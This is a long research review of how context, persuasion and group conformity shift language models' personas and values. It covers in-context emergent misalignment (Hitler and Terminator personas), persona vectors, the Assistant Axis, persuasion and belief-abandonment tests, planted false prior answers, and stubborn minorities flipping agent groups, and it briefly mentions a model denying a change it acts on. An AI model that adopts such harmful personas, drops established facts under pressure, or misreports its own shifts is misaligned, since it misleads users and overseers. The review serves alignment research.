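Most large language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of similar blocks. In each block, an attention layer gathers information from the earlier text, and a feedforward layer then processes the result with its own weights, W. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that one can delete a piece of the context, adjust W slightly, and get exactly the same output. The smallest adjustment that works is

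ΔW = (W·δA)·Aᵀ / ‖A‖²

where A is the attention layer's output without the deleted text and δA is the difference the text makes to it.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the matrix W is the single number 2, and that the attention layer produces 3 without an essay in the context and 4.5 with it. The block's next step multiplies by W, giving 2 × 3 = 6 without the essay and 2 × 4.5 = 9 with it. The model would also reach 9 without the essay if its weight were 3. At another word, the essay might raise the attention output only from 1 to 1.2, and the matching weight would be 2.4. Because the equivalent change differs from word to word, in general no single new set of weights reproduces a text's effect exactly.

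In a ten-layer transformer that had learned to fit linear functions, the two computations agreed to about one part in a million. Dherin and colleagues also compared the equivalent weight changes with those from ordinary training on the same examples. The two sets of changes reduced the model's errors at a similar rate and pointed in similar directions. In a one-layer model, a single fixed adjustment could approximate the effect of a context fairly well, even on inputs the researchers had not used to calculate the adjustment.

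This result weakens the objection that a model with fixed weights cannot take on a value from reading. While an essay is in the context window, the model behaves exactly as a model with different weights would behave without it. But this is true of any text, including a shopping list, so the result shows that context can do some of what training does without showing whether a given essay has changed the model's values or only its next few words. The stored weights never change, so the effect ends when the text is removed. The Bayesian account implies the same, since a model that loses the evidence returns to its prior.

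### Narrow examples with broad effects

Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen set of examples, can change how a model behaves on subjects far removed from the examples. For instance, models fine-tuned to write insecure code have given harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that narrow sets of bad examples in the context window, without any fine-tuning, can also lead to misaligned answers on other subjects.

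Examples that are harmless on their own can also make a model behave worse. In February 2026, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B short questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as where he was born and what music he liked. None named him or touched on politics or ethics. With about six of these facts in the context, the model identified itself as Hitler half the time. The researchers also asked it five unrelated questions, including what it would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party. Another model rated from 0 to 100 how well the answers suited a well-behaved assistant, and the average fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from about 91 to 74. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also took on the identity, but its scores on the five questions fell much less.

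The method failed on three other datasets, which contained German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names and came from the fine-tuning study that had inspired the test. Even 90 examples in the context produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the text has to point to a coherent character who appears widely in the training data. Biographical facts can together identify one person, whereas a list of birds could come from almost anyone. The explanation fits the Bayesian account well, but they offered it after seeing the results and did not measure how often each character appeared in training.

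Susceptibility also depended on which model was paired with which character. GPT-4.1 resisted the Hitler persona better than Llama did, but after a single example it answered as the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film in about 44% of cases. A general score for how easily text changes a model could therefore be misleading.

Berczi and colleagues' results pass the reach test, since the model's answers changed on subjects the facts didn't mention. They don't test persistence, because the facts were in the context for every question, or action, because the model only answered questions. There are also signs of role-play. When the context presented Hitler facts in one format and ordinary assistant answers in another, the model switched between the two characters according to the format of the question. In early follow-up work, it seemed aware only some of the time that it was imitating someone.

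The researchers also compared reading with training. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its context with ordinary assistant answers. These answers restored 68% of the lost alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14% after five passes. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, training had moved b too far for the available text to outweigh.

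### Characters inside the model

Answers alone cannot show whether a model has changed character or merely changed its wording. Researchers can look further by reading its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, explain the method. The researcher prompts a model to show a trait and then to show its opposite, and a second model discards answers that are incoherent or out of character. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two sets:

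v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

If adding v to the activations makes the trait stronger in new answers, the direction plays some part in producing it.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues traced four traits (evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour) through the pretraining of the open model OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors for these traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors also worked on the finished assistant, although their directions were still changing considerably. The later training that made the model an assistant seems to have strengthened or weakened traits it already had. However, the four traits are common in human writing, and the researchers added the vectors by hand. The findings make it plausible that reading draws on existing traits, but they don't show that it cannot also add new ones.

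In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger set of characters. They had three open models answer 240 questions as themselves and in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the default assistant. The researchers subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the default answers to get a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which they could track a conversation.

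They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. Help with coding or writing kept the models close to the default, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three away from it. The effect was strongest when the user pressed a model to reflect on its own workings, asked what its experience was like, confided emotional distress, or called for a particular literary voice. Checklists, technical explanations, editing and practical advice had the opposite effect. In one conversation, a series of ordinary how-to questions brought a model back from an unscrupulous character to something close to its default.

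That return fits a broader pattern, in which the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the answer had moved from the one before. An answer's position therefore seems to depend mainly on the current request, although users also adapt their messages to what a model has just said. A new value ought to be steadier. If an agent cares about animals when discussing ethics but not when buying mouse traps ten minutes later, it has not kept the value even within one context window.

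A model can also leave its default character without adopting bad values. Models further from the assistant end of the axis gave harmful answers more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. But an angel and a demon were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. A developer can therefore use the axis to detect that a model has left its usual character, but not to identify what replaced it. The axis does have some causal role in harmful behavior. When Lu and colleagues kept activations along it within their normal range, harmful answers to prompts that assigned a harmful role fell by nearly 60%, with no loss on tests of ability. None of the three models was a frontier model, and none used extended reasoning.

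Models may be less stable in long work sessions than the coding chats suggest. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from ten organisations on long agentic coding sessions (one ran to 9,643 steps). Many of the models drifted, some almost at once and others after tens of steps, while one barely changed. Compaction did not reliably reverse the drift. These results may differ from Lu and colleagues' because the sessions were longer, or because of what was measured, since the drift was mostly in the models' tone and how they described themselves. A coding agent can become terse and stop introducing itself as an assistant without acquiring new values.

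Some drift is just forgetting, since text can evidently lose its influence on a model while it is still in the context window. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B moved away from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to Lu and colleagues, Li's team attributed this to the model paying less attention to its opening instructions as the conversation grew.

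### Does text select a character or create a value?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the fullest statement of the selection view. It proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant. Applied to reading, the view suggests that an essay against meat makes the model more likely to continue as a character who would agree with it. The failure of the bird names and the early appearance of persona vectors both support this.

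In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether role-playing changes what a model represents as true or only what it says. They used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Llama 3.3 70B played 15 historical figures, and the probe scored statements that each figure would have believed but that are now known to be false. For Charles Darwin, one such statement was that light travels through an invisible aether. Prompts and in-context facts made the model speak in character, but the probe still classified the aether statement as false.

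Fine-tuning sometimes had a deeper effect. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, light fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. In a model with emergent misalignment, the score of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. When challenged, that model defended 56% of its false claims, while the lightly fine-tuned characters defended 14% of theirs. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play selects a persona, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview.

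The contrast may be less sharp than these figures suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment was brittle, and that its apparently quick reversal was largely an artefact of the length of the training answers. Also, a truth probe measures beliefs rather than values, and two people who agree on every fact about farming can still disagree about eating meat. If reading changes what a model chooses but not what it believes, the model may be playing a role or may have begun to want something different. Sturgeon and colleagues' experiment supports selection for facts but doesn't settle the question for values. A similar study of values would have to track the model's activations and whether it makes the relevant choices even when they set back its other aims.

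An invented value would make a better test. Researchers could devise a principle that hardly anyone has held, such as preferring the option that leaves the fewest objects touching, and show it to a model only through examples of choices, so that obedience could not explain the result. They would give a second model the same number of examples of a familiar value, such as concern for animals. If the selection view is right, the second model should adopt its value sooner and apply it in a wider range of new situations. If the first model did just as well, even when following the invented value meant sacrificing something else, that would be strong evidence against the view.

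Bigelow and colleagues also taught a model to label financial news with scrambled categories, so that, for example, "positive" no longer meant positive. The model learned the scrambled labels but needed substantially more examples than it did for the personas, which were well-known characters. Text can apparently establish an arbitrary rule, but this is only slight evidence that it can establish a new value, because a labelling rule is very different from a value.

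People who hold that text only selects among characters a model already has could explain almost any result by broadening what counts as a character. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the assistant as a patchwork of many speakers' personas, which might value things that its developers never intended. Reading could presumably produce patchworks too. In Lu and colleagues' models, between 4 and 19 dimensions captured 70% of the variation among hundreds of roles, so a text might move a model to a combination of familiar traits that no human author ever had, and the resulting character could have new priorities. The claim that text only selects is informative if its supporters say beforehand which combinations they would count as new, or use a model with published training data to predict how many examples it will take to bring out each character.

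On present evidence, selection is the better explanation for famous characters, and recombination may explain everything else. Reading can do harm in either case, since training data contains plenty of characters with terrible values. How much a change of persona matters also depends on what controls the model's behaviour. *are we aligning the model or just its mask* contrasts the view that something behind the persona controls the model with the view that the persona accounts for most of what the model does. On the second view, replacing the persona replaces the values, at least while the text remains in the context window.

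The balance could also change as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outcomes, takes up more of training. In an online discussion of *the persona selection model*, one participant said an especially important question is whether models will stay persona-like as this happens. An agent trained mainly to succeed at tasks might be harder to talk into a character. It might also have aims that no character in its training data had, and a vector built from human archetypes could miss them.

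## Experiments in which models read documents or hear arguments

Deployed models mostly read books, web pages and other people's arguments, rather than text chosen to bring out a character, as the facts about Hitler were. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the fullest experiment on such ordinary material in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They asked a model a set of questions, gave it something to discuss or read, and then asked the same questions again with the new text still in its context window.

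### Debates, books and web research

In the debate condition, two models from different families took opposite sides and tried to convince each other. In the persuasion condition, one model spent ten rounds trying to change another's mind using a single technique: information, appeals to values, social norms, empathy, or references to respected people who share the view ("elite cues"). The questions were 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that raised a possible safety problem. Geng and colleagues chose cases on which the models disagreed at the start. One dilemma was whether a city should let street artists perform without permits for amplified sound.

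In the reading condition, a model received up to 80,000 words from one of 14 political works, seven conservative and seven progressive, by writers from Edmund Burke to Bernie Sanders. It summarised the passages that best captured the spirit of the work, then answered 51 survey questions on subjects such as gun control and rents. In the research condition, the model received only the title and had to find material on the web.

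The table shows results from Geng and colleagues' experiment. Each cell gives the percentage of stated positions that changed, followed by the percentage of actions that changed.

| Model | Debate | Persuasion by information | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 / 40.6 | 72.7 / 43.3 | 13.5 / 10.1 | 1.7 / 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 / 40.0 | 27.2 / 37.8 | 18.4 / 17.8 | 10.6 / 14.9 |
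| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 / 25.6 | 9.5 / 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 / 23.3 | 10.8 / 24.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 / 17.8 | 24.4 / 19.4 | 6.7 / 15.6 | 5.3 / 10.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 / 23.9 | 37.8 / 25.0 | 12.2 / 9.1 | 10.1 / 8.1 |

Direct argument changed far more stated positions than reading did, and reading changed more than research did. Geng and colleagues suggest that research had little effect because the agents collected short excerpts and wrote brief summaries, so they never read a whole book.

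GPT-5's figures are so high partly because its opponent, Claude, often refused the safety requests, and those refusals tended to convince GPT-5 that the requests were harmful. In those cases, GPT-5 may have changed its belief about the danger while caring about safety as much as before.

The amount of text also mattered. In the persuasion condition, stated positions changed in the early rounds and then levelled off, but actions kept changing throughout the conversation. Geng and colleagues varied the length of the reading from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer extracts from conservative works generally changed more answers, while progressive works either changed answers early in the reading or hardly changed them at all.

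To find out which parts of a book changed a model's answers, Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question. On a subset of works and questions, Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading the full conservative texts, and the same share when the 200 closest sentences were missing. They conclude that a book's overall framing affects the answers more than any particular information does. That fits the Bayesian account, in which every page is further evidence about what sort of person is speaking. But the software picked sentences by similarity of meaning, so it could have missed an argument that was relevant to a question without resembling it.

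The political survey also gives some evidence on the reach test. Russell Kirk's *The Conservative Mind*, first published in 1953, changed 24 of Grok 4's 51 answers. Kirk could not have discussed some of the survey's subjects, such as a TikTok ban, so the model was probably applying a general outlook to at least some of them.

### What the models did

Geng and colleagues measured actions in two ways. For moral dilemmas, the model said what it would decide in a given role, such as a city official. For political questions, it used simulated tools to complete a task, and another model, GPT-5-mini, judged which side its choice supported. In one task, the model processed applications at a border checkpoint and turned away an applicant whose documents were missing. GPT-5-mini classified this as support for stricter immigration controls, but the rules required documents, so an official who wanted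 more open borders might have made the same decision.

Persuasion often affected models' statements and actions differently. Information-based persuasion changed 72.7% of GPT-5's stated positions but only 43.3% of its actions, while Claude's actions changed more often than its statements. The persuasion technique affected what models said but had no detectable effect on what they did. Results also depended on how models were asked for their opinions. GPT-5 switched sides most often after hearing information, but its ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 moved furthest after appeals to values.

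*The malleable mind* (AIhub, 2026), the lead researcher's summary, warns that an agent can deny having changed its position while acting as though it had. GPT-5 could be an example, since after research it changed 1.7% of its stated positions and 9.9% of its actions, but these results could also be noise. Gemini 2.5 Pro's actions changed in 23 to 33% of cases after each of the 14 works, including those by Machiavelli, Marx and Sanders. If the amount of change hardly depends on what the model has read, much of it is probably ordinary inconsistency.

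### How much of a shift is noise?

Models are especially inconsistent on questions about values. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) measured how consistently four models answered when researchers changed the questions in ways that should not matter. Consistency was 0.913 out of 1 after paraphrasing, but changing the order of the answer options cut it to 0.407, and to 0.328 for belief-style questions. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) similarly found that most results for six older models held after paraphrasing, but reordering the options substantially changed all six models' choices.

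In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), researchers measured how models' agreement with a set of opinions changed when the models were trained on different mixtures of those opinions. In most cases, reversing the order of the answer options reversed the direction of the change. Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* that the values they measured with questionnaires were only weakly related to the actions the models preferred.

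Asking the same question in the same words before and after reading removes some of these problems, but answers can still change randomly or because there is a long text in the context. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) compared models' answers to value questionnaires after simulated conversations on various topics. Mistral and Qwen models gave more stable answers than LLaMA-2 and Phi models, so the amount of incidental change depends on the model.

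Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about the treatment of animals. It has a settled answer to 60 and answers the other 40 effectively at random. If a researcher asks all 100 twice, with no reading in between, about 20 answers will change. Now suppose the model reads a long manual on ship maintenance between the two rounds. The manual doesn't mention animals, but its length disrupts the model enough that it answers 12 more questions at random, so about 26 answers change. Finally, suppose the model instead reads an essay on animal welfare that is as long as the manual.

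| Read between the two rounds | Answers changed | Towards the animals | Away from the animals | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ship manual | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Essay of equal length | 35 | 25 | 10 | +15 |

A researcher who tested only the essay would report that it changed 35% of the model's answers. The essay produced 15 more changes than reading nothing, but six of those came from its length. The researcher needs the manual as a comparison to find that the other nine came from the essay's content. Counting the direction of each change is even more informative, because random changes tend to cancel out while the essay's effect does not. One run of 100 questions is still too few. If the essay and the manual had the same effect, a gap of nine or more in either direction would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the researcher should repeat each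 condition perhaps ten times.

Geng and colleagues did not include irrelevant text for comparison. They tested whether the share of changed answers was greater than zero, and almost any inconsistency would pass that test, because a share can't be negative. But their two sets of books can serve as a rough control for each other. After the progressive works, Grok 4 changed about 20% of its choices, but its average rating on the 0 to 100 scale never moved by much more than a point. Marx's *Capital* changed 27.5% of Grok 4's choices and moved its average rating by 0.1. Many of those choices were presumably close calls.

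After the conservative works, Grok 4 changed 34% of its choices, and its average ratings moved by between 10 and 56 points. Noise is unlikely to explain a difference that large. Grok 4 leaned progressive to begin with, so the conservative books had more to change. A text that merely scrambled its answers would also have moved them towards the middle, but then a book as long as *Capital* should have scrambled them too. The books very probably changed Grok 4's stated politics, though by less than the headline figure of 27.2% suggests.

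Other researchers have used better controls. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) argues that any study attributing a change inside a model to a prompt's content should also test random text of the same length. *AMEL* (2026), which studies models used as judges, compared a baseline with no history, histories in which 90% of earlier verdicts were "yes" or 90% were "no", and an evenly split history of the same length, repeating each condition ten times. *ContextEcho* compared its long coding sessions with filler text and added control questions, such as what 7 times 8 is. On these questions, 21 of 22 models showed no drift, so the drift in how models described themselves was not a general breakdown.

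Geng and colleagues asked their questions straight after the discussion or reading, so they did not test whether any changes lasted. They also told models to pick a side without hedging. A model with no firm opinion therefore had to state one, and a slight leaning could look like a change of belief.

### Changing the order of a model's values

A text could change how a model ranks its values without changing which values it has. In *Probing the Plasticity and Correlation of LLM Value Systems*, Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried six ways of changing how eight models from three families ranked their values: a direct instruction, a rubric, examples in the context, a scenario, persuasion and a persona. Larger models' rankings were much easier to change than smaller models', and scenarios were the most effective method.

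Larger models also follow instructions better, which could account for some of the difference, since an instruction or a persona more or less specifies what the model should rank highly. The effect of a scenario is harder to explain this way. But a scenario changes the facts of the situation, and a person can put honesty first at work and kindness first at a funeral without having acquired new values.

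Tang and colleagues also found that certain values, such as privacy and respect, were correlated. Large models from different families had more similar patterns of correlation than small models from the same family. If the links are causal, an essay in favour of privacy might also lead a model to value respect more, even if the essay doesn't mention respect. That would be a form of reach that an experimenter could predict from the correlations.

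### Are newer models harder to persuade?

Newer models give way less often to bare assertions and emotional appeals, but results with actual arguments are more mixed. *Beyond Sycophancy* (Wang and Koch, 2026) tested eight models, from 2024 releases to GPT-5.4, on 78 moral dilemmas. Each model placed itself on a seven-point scale between two options. The researchers then reminded it of its answer and presented an argument for a position up to six points away.

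All eight models except DeepSeek V3.2 resisted distant positions more than near ones. Resistance usually set in between 2.3 and 3.6 points away for older or smaller models, but for newer ones it set in between 4.0 and 4.6. Newer models were therefore open to a wider range of views, though they resisted views outside that range more sharply. None of 157 arguments for a position at least four points away made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to give that exact answer, although its average answer moved slightly toward it.

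The pattern held after Wang and Koch adjusted for how persuasive another model found each argument, so weaker arguments for distant positions don't seem to explain it. It didn't appear in a set of 17 factual questions. Given this pattern, someone might shift a newer model further by arguing for several small changes in position than by arguing for one large change, but Wang and Koch did not test a sequence of arguments.

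The researchers also tested models without giving them any argument. They falsely told each model that it had previously given a different answer. GPT-4o came to prefer the planted answer to its real one in 90% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 did so in 12%. The researchers then argued for the model's original view while repeating the false reminder. Among the cases where a model had adopted the planted answer, GPT-5.4 kept it in 27% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47%.

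Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether conversational pressure could make models abandon facts, rather than values. They tried to talk eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 out of five well-established claims, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. Over 20 turns they appealed to friendship, raised sceptical doubts about whether a model can know anything, and used the model's earlier concessions against it, but offered no evidence about the claim itself. DeepSeek's reasoning model agreed that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to be "vulnerable".

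The October models generally gave way within three to eight turns. Some of the February models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted the appeals to friendship, but the researchers eventually found an approach that worked on every one. Typically, the model conceded that its confidence only reflected its training data, then applied that concession to the claim in question. Sokol and colleagues counted an attempt as a success if the model gave way in any of five runs, even if it only suspended judgement. Their results show that newer models have this weakness, but not how often it would matter in practice.

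Newer models also differ a great deal in how much persuasion affects them. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), Gemini 3.1 tried to persuade other models in several settings. Its estimated effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 was −0.003 in one setting and 0.09 in another, and neither was clearly different from zero. On the same scale, its effects were 0.67 and 0.48 on Gemma 4-31B, and 0.54 and 0.18 on GPT-5.4 Mini. In a third setting, persuasion had no effect on GPT-5.4 Mini and pushed Gemma slightly in the opposite direction.

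More capable models are also more persuasive. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus overturned between 38% and 82% of the verdicts of other models acting as judges, across a dozen comparisons. Claude Opus was always more successful against models from its own family, overturning between 62% and nearly 100% of their verdicts, and GPT-5.4 was usually more successful against its own family too. If a company runs many copies of one model, a copy that adopts a bad idea may therefore be unusually good at persuading the others.

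### Good reasons and mere pressure

A model that nobody could persuade would be of little use as a reader. A model should give animal suffering more weight if an essay on farming reports a sound investigation showing that animals suffer more than the model had believed, but not if a user just asks "are you sure?" ten times. Either can change its answer in the same way.

Guo and Cui (2026), in *BeliefScope*, separate the two by varying them independently. Some versions of a case include relevant new evidence and some don't. Some also include a person with a stake in the outcome who presses for the same conclusion, while others mention that person without any pressure. Let Y(e, p) be the model's average probability for the conclusion, with e = 1 if there is evidence and p = 1 if there is pressure. The effects of evidence and pressure are then

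E = ½[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) + Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

P = ½[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) + Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the claim that a warehouse should replace its glue traps. A veterinary report raises this to 70%, an insistent manager raises it to 55%, and the two together raise it to 80%. The report adds 30 points without the manager and 25 with the manager, so the average effect of evidence is 27.5 points. The manager adds 15 points without the report and 10 with it, so the average effect of pressure is 12.5 points. An experimenter who tested only the combination would see a 40-point shift and could not tell how much of it was warranted.

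Guo and Cui ran the full design on two small models, using 36 scenarios in fields from medicine to finance. Broad differences between the models depended on the choice of control and on how the models had to answer, so a single score for "open-mindedness" would be unreliable. When the researchers told models to ignore pressure, some moved in the opposite direction from what the person wanted, which is still a response to pressure.

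The method works best when people agree on what counts as evidence. A veterinary report is evidence about pain, but it can't establish how much a mouse's pain should weigh against the price of a trap. People arguing about that usually appeal to consistency, for example by asking why someone who objects to cruelty to dogs accepts cruelty to mice. Such an argument adds no facts, so it would be hard to classify under Guo and Cui's definition, but it may still be a good reason to change one's mind.

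Wang and Koch argue that a model's resistance to a view should depend on the strength of the reasons it hears, not on who gives them or how many people agree. They add that resistance shouldn't depend on how far the view is from the model's own, since a distant view can still be correct. Sokol and colleagues give more weight to stability. They draw on Wittgenstein's idea that inquiry is possible only if some certainties stay fixed, and argue that a model should keep a few commitments even when it can't answer general scepticism.

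The two positions conflict when a model meets an argument that it can't refute. For 2 + 2 = 4, Sokol and colleagues are surely right, because a hidden flaw in the argument is far more likely than a flaw in arithmetic. Their case is weaker for values, because slaveholders were also certain of their central commitments, and a model that protected all of its central commitments would also protect the mistaken ones. A model could instead admit that it has no answer and keep its view for now, as people often do. Sokol and colleagues report that none of their models did this at the point where it gave in to the argument.

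Experiments could look for signs that a model has been worn down without settling the philosophical questions. A model that responds to reasons should change little when a persuader repeats a point in different words, and should reach much the same conclusion whichever side speaks last. In Geng and colleagues' conversations, stated positions changed mostly in the early rounds, as one would expect if the arguments caused the changes. But early agreement out of politeness would produce the same pattern, and the study had no condition with pressure alone to rule that out.

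### Training models to resist and to accept persuasion

Developers can train a model to resist persuasion, but this can also make it ignore good corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) found that models trained only to resist persuasion could no longer accept correct answers from others, while models trained only to accept it became easier to mislead. Training on both kinds of example gave the best overall accuracy.

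Later work has made this balance look harder to achieve. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on questions with known answers. The user responded to correct answers by suggesting a wrong one and asking if the model was sure, and to wrong answers by supplying a reference note containing the evidence. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure, while Qwen3 8B abandoned 17.1%. The four models corrected between 54% and 64% of their mistakes when given the note, but fewer when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

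Ma and colleagues then trained the models to resist pressure, to accept evidence, or to do both. On one set of fact-checking questions, resistance training reduced Llama 3.1's rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points, but also reduced its rate of correcting mistakes by around 50 points. Training on both goals helped, but Llama 3.1 failed to improve on both together in one of the four sets of questions, and Qwen3 failed in three. The researchers traced the two behaviours to heavily overlapping parts of the network, which may explain why changing one so often affects the other. They also tried to separate the two by adjusting the models' internal signals, but the gains were modest and depended on the model.

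Results also vary with the model being trained. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised resistance to persuasion from 35.7 to 79.3% in Mistral 7B and to 98.6% in GPT-4o mini, but left Llama models below 14%. High resistance is desirable only if the model still listens to people who are right. Models may already listen less to people who are right than to people who are wrong, since *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that the harm from groups of mistaken peers exceeded the benefit from groups of correct ones.

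All of this training relied on an answer key, which let the researchers reward a model for changing its answer when it was wrong and keeping it when it was right. No such key exists for questions of value, such as how much a mouse's pain matters. To train the same skill for values, developers would have to decide which arguments should persuade the model, so their views would partly shape what it treats as a good reason.

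## Experiments on copying the majority and trusting sources

An agent that works with others often sees their choices but not their reasons. A booking agent, for example, might notice that most of its colleagues pick meat-free restaurants. If models adopt the majority's choice more often than the majority's share of the group would predict, a preference could persist in the group without any agent arguing for it. The effect may also depend on who the other agents are and whether the model can tell which of them to believe.

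### How strongly models follow a majority

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly a majority influences a model's opinion, using groups of 50 copies of the same model. Each copy supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At every step, the researchers picked one copy at random, showed it a list of the other 49 copies' opinions, and asked which of the two opinions it wanted to support. The copy had no memory of earlier steps, could not see its own previous opinion, and had to reply with the opinion alone. The researchers tested nine models, including Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, but a few were trivial, such as cats or dogs.

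Almost all the results fitted one S-shaped acquisition curve,

P = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

where P is the probability that an agent picks the first opinion, and m is the share of agents who support that opinion minus the share who support the other. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The model's own leaning is h, which is positive if it prefers the first opinion, and β is the strength of the majority's pull. The researchers fitted each pair of opinions separately, so the S-shape can't come from pooling opinions that a model likes with ones that it dislikes.

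For a model with no leaning, β is the slope of the curve at an even split. Copying in proportion gives a slope of 1, so a β above 1 means the model joins a narrow majority with a probability greater than the majority's share. The conformist equation gives a slope of 1 + D/2, which never exceeds 1.5. The table shows how often a model with no leaning would join the majority under each formula.

| Share of others in the majority | Copying in proportion | Conformist equation, D = 1 | tanh curve, β = 1 | tanh curve, β = 2 | tanh curve, β = 3.5 |
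|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 60% | 69% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 78% | 69% | 83% | 94% |
| 80% | 80% | 90% | 77% | 92% | 99% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 98% | Over 99% |

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia had already run a similar test with meaningless labels, such as "Opinion A" and "Opinion B", in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024). Groups of GPT-4 Turbo reached agreement about as fast as the formula predicts for a β of 3.75, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was well above 3.5 even in groups of 1,000. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku followed the majority much less, and GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes slightly favoured the minority label when the majority was narrow. The stronger models chose the majority's label at a rate well above its share of the group, and that rate rose more steeply than the conformist equation allows, while the weakest models copied the majority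 at most roughly in proportion to its share.

The two papers differ on the effect of group size. In the earlier one, β fell as groups grew, so agreement became impractical beyond about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and about 80 for GPT-4o. In the later one, β stayed level or rose slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. The later paper used newer models and real opinions, and either change could explain the difference.

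### Groups stuck on the opinion they like less

A strong pull toward the majority can hold a group at an opinion that its members would not otherwise choose. Suppose that β is 2 and that a model slightly prefers meat-free restaurants, picking one 60% of the time when the other agents are evenly split (h = 0.1). If more than about 40% of a large group choose meat-free restaurants at the start, the share climbs to about 99%. If fewer do, it drops below 4% and stays there. The group can no longer get stuck at this low share if the model's preference is strong enough. When β is 2, the model must pick its favourite about 74% of the time at an even split, and when β is 3, it must do so 93% of the time.

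By this reasoning, De Marzo and colleagues calculated that groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on the less preferred side of more than 60% of the opinion pairs. The figure was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% for GPT-5 mini. They tested the theory by starting groups with 95% of agents on the less preferred side, and it correctly predicted which groups would stay there and which would move back to the preferred side. For example, Gemma's agents always settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification" when they started evenly divided. When only 30% supported self-identification at the start, some groups settled on each side, and when 10% did, virtually all settled on "biological sex classification". On energy, Gemma's agents chose renewables whatever the starting split.

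De Marzo and colleagues also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. On the gender question, adding 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary ones reversed the group's opinion, and the reversal lasted after they were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents changed the group's opinion only temporarily. For some opinions and models, a stubborn group less than a tenth the size of the ordinary one was enough.

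The researchers call such outcomes misalignment, meaning only that a group has settled on the opposite of what it would choose from an even start, as when a group of cat-lovers ends up supporting dogs. No individual agent retained the new opinion, which persisted only in the list, much as it would in a shared memory file.

### Headcount or repetition?

A list of 49 opinions repeats the majority's words dozens of times, and repetition alone can sway a model. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) separates the effect of repetition from the effect of how many people agree. The researchers gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event, and asked which detail was right. When one table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, models tended to believe the agency.

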